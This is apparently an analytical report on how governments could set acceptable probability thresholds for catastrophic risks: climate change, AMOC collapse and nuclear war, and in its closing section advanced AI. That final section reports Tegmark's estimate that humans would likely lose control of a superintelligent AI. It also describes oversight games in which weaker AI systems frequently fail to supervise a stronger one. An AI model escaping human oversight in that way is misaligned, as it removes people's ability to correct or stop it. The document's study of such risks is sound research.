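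The committee was willing to miss 2°C more often than not, but wanted 4°C to be almost ruled out. This is sensible if harm rises steeply with temperature. The environmental group Sandbag complained in *Reviewing the 4th carbon budget* that the objective implied unusually low odds of staying below 2°C, such as 37%. In the call for evidence for its *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget*, the committee no longer gave a figure for 4°C and described its objective as "a very low chance" of exceeding that temperature.

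Turning a limit on 4°C into a limit on collapse requires the probability that 4°C would cause collapse, which the committee did not give. If that probability were one in ten, a 1% chance of 4°C would mean a 0.1% risk of collapse by that route. Over a century, that is about the same as ONR's upper line for a nuclear accident with 100 or more deaths. Warming between 2°C and 4°C could add a larger risk, even if it had only a 1% chance of causing collapse. Sandbag's figure puts the chance of that much warming at about 62%, so the added risk would be about 0.6%, six times the risk from 4°C. A strict limit on the chance of 4°C would then leave most of the risk in place. The Climate Change Committee later warned in *Why do we look at high warming levels* (2020) that abrupt and irreversible changes "are not confined to a 4°C world".

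The 1% also depended on global emissions cuts that have not happened. The committee wanted worldwide greenhouse gas emissions to fall to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year by 2050. In 2024 they reached a record 56.8 billion tonnes (Choudhary, 2026, *At Bonn Conference, Scientists Warn 1.5°C Threshold Could Be Breached*). No rule required anyone to recalculate the chance of 4°C of warming when emissions left the recommended path, or to act if that chance passed 1%.

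The BBC's *Government told to prepare for 2C warming by 2050* reports that in October 2025 British advisers told ministers to plan protection against floods and heat for at least 2°C of warming by 2050, although they still thought the 1.5°C goal was possible. These positions are compatible because a government can aim for 1.5°C while preparing to miss it. Its temperature target is therefore poor evidence of the risk it expects to run.

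*Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin, 2024) offers an explanation for why collapse hardly appears in debates about who should bear the costs of climate policy. Philosophers set the permissible level of warming by asking, for example, when it would prolong poverty or deprive people of food and healthcare. Any target that passes such a test already excludes catastrophe, so they don't have to ask how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. McLaughlin argues that this reasoning fails once countries miss the target. The explanation seems to fit governments as well as philosophers, since the Paris Agreement sets no further limit if warming passes 2°C. Human activity had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025.

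### Weitzman's fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the extreme outcomes should dominate the analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if the concentration of CO₂ doubles. He averaged 22 studies and took them to imply a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gas from thawing soils. If $g$ measures how strongly the climate amplifies its own warming, sensitivity is

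$$S = \frac{1.2}{1 - g}$$

A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to $g \approx 0.83$. Weitzman added 0.067 for thawing soils, which raises $g$ to about 0.895 and $S$ to 11.5°C. The same addition raises a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C, because a small increase in $g$ raises $S$ sharply when $g$ is already near 1. He rounded these results down to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

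Weitzman's main argument concerned how quickly the probability falls as outcomes get worse. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. He argued that ignorance itself makes the tail fatter. Nobody has observed a world 10°C warmer, so its probability cannot be estimated from past data.

A simplified example shows why this matters. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose falls to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth have the following probabilities.

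| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each disaster is ten times rarer than the one before but contributes ten times as much to the expected value of an extra dollar. If the series continues forever, the total is infinite, and a society that took that total literally would give up nearly everything today to have slightly more in the worst future. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". If each disaster were instead a thousand times rarer than the last, the contributions would shrink and an analyst could safely ignore the extremes.

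Weitzman avoided the conclusion that people should spend an infinite amount by capping the loss with a figure resembling the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation or the natural world. The answer depends heavily on the cap. In the example, the total is 11 if the calculation stops at a hundredth of present consumption and 111 if it stops at a thousandth. A cost-benefit test for climate policy therefore depends on a judgement about how bad the end of civilisation would be, and estimates of ordinary damage are of little help in making it.

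The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. In the example, the infinity disappears if survivors can always produce a tenth of what people consume now, or if the probabilities fall faster. The theorem is also too general to guide spending. If an unbounded loss with a fat tail justifies unlimited sacrifice, then asteroids, engineered viruses and climate change would each justify spending the whole budget. Warming of 10°C would also take a long time, so people could see it coming and change course, although that helps less if the damage is already irreversible.

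Nordhaus was right about the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's argument. Weitzman (2011) conceded that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to their technical form, but this gave up little, because a finite but very large loss can still outweigh everything else in the calculation. This matters for setting a threshold because a policy with a 67% chance of success could be fairly safe or reckless, depending on how bad the outcomes are in the other third of cases.

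Later evidence has weakened Weitzman's temperature estimates more than his argument. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2°C to 4.5°C and could not exclude much higher values. By 2021 it had narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C, and its wider range of 2°C to 5°C leaves roughly a 5% chance of anything higher. Applying Weitzman's formula to 5°C, with the same allowance for thawing soils, gives 6.9°C. The warming from a doubling of CO₂ that has a 5% chance of being exceeded has therefore dropped from 11.5°C to about 7°C. The IPCC gives no comparable figure for a 1% chance, so Weitzman's 20°C can't be updated in the same way.

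That narrowing may not be permanent. The Earth is now gaining heat faster than scientists expected, and Piers Forster, who leads the annual update of the climate indicators, said in June 2026 that this could point to a higher climate sensitivity. The narrower range also describes only how much the planet will warm. Scientists have learned much less about whether food supplies and governments would withstand 4°C of warming, and the distribution of possible damage to them may have as fat a tail as before.

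### Starting from the harm

An alternative is to name an intolerable outcome and estimate how its probability changes over time. Britain's Foreign Office commissioned a risk assessment of this kind in 2015, led by David King, the government's climate envoy, with colleagues from the United States, China and India. King and colleagues chose limits that people would want to avoid crossing, such as heat in which a human body cannot cool itself, and estimated how the chance of crossing them grew, whereas a conventional projection gives the most likely warming in 2100. On the highest emissions path they considered, warming of 7°C was very unlikely by 2100 but became more likely than not during the following century, a change that an assessment ending in 2100 would have missed. They left political leaders to decide what probability was tolerable.

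Luke Kemp and ten colleagues applied similar reasoning to collapse in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They argued that scientists had neglected warming of 3°C or more and the ways it might cause mass death, and proposed a research programme on both. They defined "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. This definition contains most of what a threshold needs because it specifies a harm and its minimum size, though the exact period would still have to be set. Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the probability or say what level would be acceptable.

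Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate research already relied too much on extreme scenarios, because thousands of studies assumed growth in coal use that now looks implausible. Both sides have a point, since the literature can have too many improbable emissions paths and still too little work on how societies break down. A crop model run at 5°C, for example, counts as research on extreme warming, but it doesn't show whether a failed harvest would lead to war.

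Toby Ord finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming would end humanity directly. McLaughlin replies that indirect routes are more plausible, for example if harvests fail while states are fighting and diseases are spreading. These could begin at much lower temperatures, but they are harder to quantify because each step depends on what people decide to do. Publicising the worst cases can also backfire, since Britain's climate advisers have found that talk of 4°C of warming can put people off preparing for climate change altogether.

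### The insurer's 1-in-200 rule

*Planetary Solvency* (2025), by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and researchers at the University of Exeter, argues that governments should regularly assess whether nature can go on supporting the economy, much as an actuary checks whether an insurer can pay its claims. It warns that climate shocks could halve the world's output between 2070 and 2090.

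Their most quoted figure, more than 4 billion deaths, describes the top band of a severity scale, alongside warming of 3°C or more by 2050. It does not come from a model of deaths. To reach 3°C by 2050, the planet would have to warm by about 0.65°C per decade from now on, well over twice the recent rate of 0.27°C. The figure is therefore of little use as an estimate to compare with a threshold.

European and British regulators require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the next year. People often call a loss at that threshold a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer whose capital falls below the required level must give its regulator a plan to restore it. If its capital falls below a second, lower level, the insurer can lose its licence.

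Carbon budgets accept far more risk than this rule allows. A 67% budget carries a 33% chance of missing the target, which is 66 times the insurer's 0.5%. On the 2026 figures, the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 2°C is about 1,000 billion tonnes. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the budget for a 99.5% chance would be about 370 billion tonnes, or roughly nine years of current emissions. Allowing for uncertainty about warming after net zero would leave little or nothing. However, this comparison treats exceeding 2°C as if it were bankruptcy. Using the rule properly would mean applying it to an outcome from which society could not recover.

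Applied to collapse, the rule is far too loose. A 0.5% risk every year adds up to about 39% over a century, and the yearly figure is 500 times ONR's upper line for an accident that kills 100 people. Regulators can tolerate this risk for insurers because when one fails, another company takes over the policies, a compensation scheme pays many of the claims, and the shareholders bear much of the loss. No competitor or outside source of capital could rescue a failed planet. If 0.5% were the limit for a century, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 20,000, still five times ONR's line.

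The rule has another weakness that Weitzman would have noticed. It limits the probability that an insurer's losses exceed its capital but ignores the size of the shortfall. An insurer with a 0.4% chance of a shortfall passes whether it would be short by a million pounds or ten billion. For societal collapse, the size of the loss beyond the threshold and whether anyone recovers from it matter most.

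An insurer's duty to be able to survive a bad year does carry over to climate policy. The equivalent of an insurer's capital might be grain reserves, spare farmland, flood defences and electricity grids that still work in extreme heat. A government could require its food system to withstand a 1-in-200-year failure of several major harvests at once. It could test and enforce this rule without knowing the probability of global collapse, although climate change would keep altering how severe a 1-in-200-year failure is.

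### The Atlantic circulation

A threshold is easier to define for a single physical event, such as the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salty surface water and make it less likely to sink. As Carbon Brief recounts, the oceanographer Henry Stommel proposed in 1961 that enough fresh water could push such a system into a second, weaker state, and that restoring the original conditions would not be enough to reverse the change. The IPCC expects that a collapse would shift the tropical rain belt southwards, weaken the African and Asian monsoons and dry out Europe. Alsaker (2026), in *Ocean current Europe depends on is at risk of collapsing*, adds harsher winters in northern Europe and higher seas along North American coasts.

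In 2021 the IPCC had "medium confidence" that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. That phrase describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability, so it cannot show whether the risk was above or below a threshold such as 5%.

The end date was also misleadingly reassuring. In 2025 Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined climate model runs that extended to 2300 or 2500. The Guardian's *Collapse of critical Atlantic current is no longer low-likelihood, study finds* (2025) reports that the circulation collapsed in 70% of the runs with rising emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. The point of no return was likely to come within a few decades, but the collapse itself might follow 50 to 100 years later. These percentages are shares of a limited set of model runs, and they equal probabilities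 only if each run is equally likely to be right. Models built on the same code can also have the same errors.

A study in April 2026 compared models with observations and projected that the AMOC would be about 51% weaker by 2100. *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) corrects some journalists who reported this as a 50% chance of passing the tipping point. That month, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf gave his own judgement that the chance of a shutdown was "more than 50%". In July, *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests* (Thorsson, 2026) reported an estimate for a different event, a collapse that would now happen even if warming stopped. Philip Holden and colleagues put the chance of this at 10% to 23%, depending on how much meltwater is running off Greenland.

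Rahmstorf is also one of the few scientists to have said what would be tolerable. In *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, he recalls that when he and others thought the chance of collapse was about 5%, they already said it was too high. This implies that he would tolerate only a lower probability, but not how much lower, since he might also reject 1%. Still, a specialist judged a specific probability of a specific harm unacceptable, and even the lowest of Holden's estimates is twice as high.

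A limit on the probability that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) collapses avoids several of the problems with a limit on societal collapse. Oceanographers can define AMOC collapse by the volume of water that flows north each second, which instruments across the Atlantic have measured since 2004. Several groups can model it independently, and they don't have to predict how parliaments or armies would react. The one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples similarly covers only the escape of a particle, not its later effects.

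Like the Mars limit, a limit on the chance of AMOC collapse can be compared with a limit on societal collapse only after estimating how likely the first is to cause the second. Suppose a government will accept a 0.1% chance that an AMOC collapse brings down global society. If one AMOC collapse in a hundred would do so, the government can tolerate a 10% chance of AMOC collapse, but if one in ten would, it can tolerate only 1%. Rahmstorf's objection to a 5% chance of AMOC collapse doesn't depend on this calculation, because famine in the regions that rely on the monsoons would be reason enough.

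The limit should apply to crossing the tipping point, because the current will stop only decades after its collapse has become inevitable. That makes the threshold harder to monitor, since instruments measure the flow and not whether its decline has become irreversible. Model projections also differ. In Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good*, Valentin Portmann, who worked on the April study, says that the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between models and is not strongly linked to future emissions. Drijfhout's results seem to show a large effect of emissions, but they cover a much longer period. Both could be right, because emissions may make little difference to the current by 2100 and a large difference by 2300.

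If Holden's estimate is correct, cutting emissions can no longer keep the total risk within a 5% limit. Governments could still limit how much risk they add. Moving from low to rising emissions raised the share of model runs that ended in collapse by 45 percentage points, nine times the total risk that Rahmstorf once considered too high.

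## What probability of nuclear war does policy accept?

The United States limits the probability that one of its nuclear weapons will go off by accident, but no government appears to have published a limit on the probability of nuclear war. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists the accident limits. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in a plane crash, a fire or other abnormal conditions. If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

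### Limits on accidental detonation

Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set these limits in 1968. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains that agencies had been calculating probabilities that nobody could compare. Some assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

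An earlier proposal, from a 1955 Army study, was based on what the public might tolerate. The study examined 50 years of American natural disasters and suggested allowing accidental nuclear explosions as often as equally destructive earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. Its limits were 1 in 100,000 a year for weapons above 10 megatons and 1 in 125 a year for those of 1 to 10 kilotons. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, tried to reconstruct the reasoning. He notes that the area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield could go off about 4.6 times as often for the same expected damage. The Army's figures roughly fit this pattern, which is equivalent to an F-N line with a slope of 1.

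The comparison with natural disasters makes less sense. They killed about 500 Americans a year, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 would match that average toll only if one bomb killed 50 million people, nearly a third of the population at the time. A 1957 review of the Army study also doubted the comparison, because people tend to see earthquakes as unavoidable but would blame an "irresponsible" military for a nuclear accident.

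Walske's limits apply to single weapons and single accidents, so the total risk depends on how many there are of each. If 3,750 warheads each exactly met the per-weapon limit, the chance of an accidental detonation would be about 1 in 270,000 over the warheads' whole lifetime. The per-accident limit could allow a larger risk over the same period. American forces had more than 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. At three a year, weapons that exactly met the per-accident limit would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of a detonation each year.

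Engineers cannot test a weapon a million times to check that it meets the limits. Soon after 1968, a safety group at Sandia Laboratories, which designs parts of American warheads, concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to provide useful statistics. When the group burned and crushed components, switches and circuit boards failed in ways that surprised the engineers. Designers now rely on several barriers, which together meet the limits only if they fail independently. Weaver reports that only half the American stockpile had this kind of protection by 1990, more than 20 years after Walske set the limits.

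All these limits apply only before a weapon receives the signals that enable it to explode. They do not cover the chance that a president sends those signals, including in response to a false alarm.

### Has any government set a limit for war?

Hellman extended the Army's method to war. If an all-out nuclear exchange killed 100 million Americans, keeping expected deaths at the level of natural disasters would require a probability of

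$$\frac{500}{100{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{200{,}000} \text{ a year}$$

He does not endorse this method, and he notes that the limit would be stricter if it accounted for human extinction or unborn generations. Even so, FAS's *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* quotes his preliminary finding that the actual risk was at least 100 times higher than the limit.

Hellman's campaign for a serious study of the risk led Congress to order one, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works on defence. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) urged the study's committee to establish the "maximal acceptable" yearly probability of a full-scale nuclear war, and asked whether 0.01% or 0.001% would be low enough. He suggested that the limit might need to fall over time, since people might accept a yearly risk for a decade that they would reject for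 a century.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first report of a National Academies committee, neither estimated the probability of nuclear war nor proposed a limit on it. The committee found little direct evidence for an estimate. It also found many routes to war, which depend on each other and on what leaders believe and intend. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given these uncertainties and decision-makers' different attitudes to risk. The committee thought risk analysis could still help with narrower questions, such as which of two changes would reduce a risk more. Some of the assumptions behind American strategy are classified, so an unpublished limit could exist.

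American officials have estimated the probability of nuclear war without saying what probability would be acceptable. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) includes estimates of 10% a year from the early 1950s, a median of 0.5% from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1970, and 0.1% or less from the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1983. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is 22%. If the Joint Chiefs believed their estimate and still supported US nuclear strategy, they accepted that risk, presumably because they thought the alternatives were worse.

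### Why deterrence involves accepting a risk

A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks there is some chance that the other side will carry it out. Suppose an attacker would gain $G$ from a successful invasion and lose $L$ in a nuclear war, and that the chance of nuclear retaliation is $r$. The invasion is a bad bet if

$$rL > (1-r)G$$

If an attacker would lose 100 times what it could gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, but a zero chance is not. The defender therefore has to keep nuclear war possible, which becomes a real danger if an enemy misjudges the threat or attacks anyway. A 1995 US Strategic Command report, quoted in Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommended that the United States not seem too rational, because an "essential sense of fear is the working force of deterrence".

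Deterring a nuclear attack should require less risk of nuclear war than using nuclear threats against conventional invasion or coercion. Scouras describes the Cold War view that submarines, bombers and land-based missiles made massive retaliation virtually certain, so neither side had a reason to strike first. On that view, the risk was only residual, and arms control could reduce it further.

Supporters of deterrence can also argue that the risk of nuclear war should be set against the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Suppose that without them the great powers would fight a war that killed 50 million people once every 50 years on average, and that nuclear weapons prevent nine out of ten such wars. That saves 900,000 lives a year in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the break-even risk is

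$$\frac{900{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.09\% \text{ a year}$$

or about 1 in 1,100. If it would kill 5 billion, the figure falls to about 1 in 5,600. All these inputs are guesses, and the most important one, the number of wars that deterrence has prevented, may be impossible to establish. But the calculation shows why a strict engineering limit would not persuade someone who believes in deterrence. Refusing to license a reactor leaves people with another source of electricity, whereas giving up nuclear weapons might bring back world wars.

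*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) summarises a long-running dispute between two political scientists. Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war nearly zero, and Scott Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could still cause one. The risk is far below the break-even level if Waltz is right, but it could be above that level if Sagan is, even though no leader wants a nuclear war.

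The same disagreement applies to how ready a country's missiles should be. Keeping them ready to launch at short notice may discourage a surprise attack, but it leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. The safer alert level depends on which danger is greater, so a government cannot just choose the policy that looks more cautious.

### Hellman's 1% a year

Hellman first estimated the risk in 2008, by breaking one route to nuclear war into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, or 6% a year, and one of the three became such a crisis. He guessed that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10% to 50% chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives

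$$0.06 \times \frac{1}{3} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \approx 0.02\% \text{ to } 0.5\% \text{ a year}$$

Hellman put the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power plant below 0.0001% a year. He wrote that, by his estimates, deterrence exposes people to as much risk as living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear plants. The comparison understates the difference in harm, because a full-scale war would kill far more people than a reactor accident.

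By 2021 Hellman preferred a simpler method, which was to start from two extremes and narrow the range. A risk of 10% a year seemed too high to him, since the world would then have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. He also thought 0.1% a year was too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises, and he thought at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He settled on 1% a year as the nearest power of ten, with a range of about 0.3% to 3%.

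Hellman's case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was, and people who took part in it disagreed widely. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. With 15 such crises in 1,000 years, Kennedy's odds give an average risk of 0.5% to 0.75% a year, while Bundy's give 0.015%, well below the level that Hellman ruled out.

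Later evidence suggests Bundy was too optimistic. American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, or that the submarines their destroyers were harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of using it. But Baum and colleagues note that other accounts deny the submarine came close to firing.

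The absence of nuclear war since 1955 is weak evidence about the size of the yearly risk. The chance of getting through 66 years without one is 94% at a yearly risk of 0.1% and 52% at 1%, so the record would be unsurprising at either level. At 3% the chance is 13%, which is low but not low enough to rule out that level of risk.

### Modelling false alarms and other routes

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied one way a nuclear war could start without either side intending it. In this scenario, a false alarm convinces American or Russian leaders that missiles are on their way, and they launch what they believe is a counterattack.

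In the American system they describe, operators investigate when one set of sensors detects a possible attack. If a second set, such as radar, seems to confirm it, officers assess the threat, and the warning goes to the president if confidence in it is high. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year, but either zero or two a year reached the second stage. The model combines these rates with the chance of a crisis between the two countries, the time available to resolve an alarm and the chance that a leader decides to launch.

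Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half the mean risk came from periods of low tension. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

The highest results are partly due to how the model handles events that have never happened. It initially assumes that the chance of a leader launching after a serious false warning is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%, then adjusts for occasions when nobody launched. After $n$ such occasions the average probability is $1/(n+2)$, which is 20% after three and about 8% after ten. Someone who thought leaders would almost never trust a lone warning would start with a much lower probability. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their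 probabilities are probably too high, but they also left out many routes to war.

Their comparison of safety measures depends less on these uncertain starting values. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each was confident that the other was doing the same, leaders would have more time to check a warning. In the model, this cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An ALARP rule would favour the change if it cost little and did not weaken deterrence, even if nobody knew whether the risk was above a fixed limit.

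Baum and colleagues later tried to cover every important route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios in two groups. In one group, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of a war or crisis. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to calculate a total probability because historians disagree about how close those incidents came to war.

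### What the estimates imply over 50 years

At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

To keep the chance over 50 years below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be below

$$1 - 0.99^{1/50} \approx 0.02\%$$

or about 1 in 5,000. The table applies the same calculation to the main estimates. Williams and colleagues' figure spreads their experts' 5% over the years to 2045. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated the chance of a war that destroyed every principal city in the United States, Russia and China, according to ajj.

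| Source | Event | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1% to 22% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% | 14% to 78% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 36% (1% to 97%) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.24% | 11% |
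| Lloyd's, 2018 | Destruction of the main American, Russian and Chinese cities | 0.11% | 5% |

Only two of the estimated ranges come near a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, and only at their lowest ends. Both estimates leave out other routes to war. The limit is lenient by industrial standards, at 20 times ONR's upper line for nuclear accidents. With three accidents a year, Walske's limits would permit a yearly risk of accidental detonation about 3,000 times smaller than a 1% risk of nuclear war. The United States therefore seems to hold its warheads to a much stricter safety standard than its strategy for using them, though the difference could be justified if deterrence prevents enough other harm.

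An average can also understate the risk in the most dangerous years. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to a game of Russian roulette every 15 years, and the danger during the war to a game every year. With one bullet in six chambers, that would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to 17%. A government that adopted a limit would need a rule for periods of high risk, perhaps like the asteroid thresholds, which call for stronger action as the probability rises.

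### From nuclear war to collapse

None of these figures is the probability of societal collapse. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for convenience, though he notes that a nuclear war could stay limited. A single weapon used at sea would end the long period without nuclear war but leave most societies intact.

Famine is the most likely route from a large war to a global collapse. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain wouldn't wash it out, and block sunlight and shorten growing seasons for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of them would starve, many in countries that took no part in the fighting.

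These estimates depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Critics objected that the simulation assumed too little fuel in the burning cities. The National Academies list nuclear winter among the effects that are not yet well known or are hard to quantify, and report that the social and political effects are also poorly understood.

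Researchers disagree about the worst outcome too. Barrett and colleagues think that a large war could lead to the collapse of civilisation and even human extinction, while *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) classes nuclear war as a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. A famine that killed billions would be a global catastrophe, but whether it led to a lasting collapse would depend on the survivors' ability to keep farms, power supplies and governments working.

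The probability of collapse from nuclear war is the probability of war multiplied by the probability that the war causes collapse. The table shows the result for a 1% yearly risk of war. It also shows the highest yearly risk of war that would keep the risk of collapse within 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ONR's upper line.

| Chance that a nuclear war causes collapse | Yearly risk of collapse if the risk of war is 1% | Yearly limit on war |
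|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50,000 |

If Hellman's estimate of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war is right, the risk of collapse exceeds ONR's threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year unless fewer than one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause collapse. At the 0.24% a year implied by Williams and colleagues' survey, the cut-off is about one war in 240.

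Governments can lower either the chance of nuclear war or the chance that a war causes societal collapse. Stored food, cold-tolerant crops and plans for sharing supplies could make collapse less likely after a war, and countries without nuclear weapons can prepare them too. Halving the chance that a war causes collapse reduces the risk of collapse from nuclear war as much as halving the chance of war, and it doesn't weaken anyone's deterrent. But it would not prevent deaths from the attacks themselves.

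## How are risk thresholds used for advanced AI?

Several researchers have proposed ways to put a number on the acceptable risk from advanced AI, but the companies that build it still rely mainly on capability thresholds.

### Russell's limit and Tegmark's constant

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the risk limits for nuclear plants. He argues that the limit on the risk of human extinction should be far stricter, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Over a century, that amounts to between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

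The nuclear limits support a strict rule, but Russell's figures don't follow from them. His range is 1,000 to 10,000 times stricter than ONR's upper line for an accident with 100 or more deaths, but extinction would kill 82 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths. His limits allow 8 to 82 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.001 at ONR's line. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the death toll, the limit for extinction would be about 8,000 to 80,000 times lower than Russell's.

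The answer also depends on which industry AI is compared with. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. There is no special reason to choose nuclear power as the comparison. A more natural defence of Russell's range is that it matches Adrian Kent's estimate of the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. By this argument, AI should add no more danger than nature already does, though Kent rejected the same argument when physicists used it for colliders.

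Russell's limit is yearly, whereas researchers and company leaders usually give the total chance of disaster, often without a date. A 10% chance over ten years averages about 1.05% a year, roughly a million times Russell's looser limit. Comparing the ten-year figure directly with his yearly limit would wrongly give a ratio of ten million.

A company would also struggle to prove that it met the limit, because its safety argument might be wrong. If a flaw in the argument would leave a 1 in 10 chance of extinction, the chance of such a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10 million. Until someone can be that confident, Russell's limit would in effect ban any AI that might be capable of causing extinction.

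Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed in 2025 that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. It is named after Arthur Compton, whose three in a million was a limit, but Tegmark's constant is an estimate, so a company could calculate it without saying what value would make it stop. Tegmark hoped that if several companies did the calculation, the results would create the political will for international rules.

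Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT attempted part of the calculation. They modelled oversight as a contest in which weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one, and rated both sides' skill on a chess-style scale. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the most favourable of four games and about 9% in the least favourable. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%. The games are much simpler than controlling a superintelligence, so getting from those results to his 90% estimate depends mostly on judgement.

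### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. They therefore propose that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on what a model can do.

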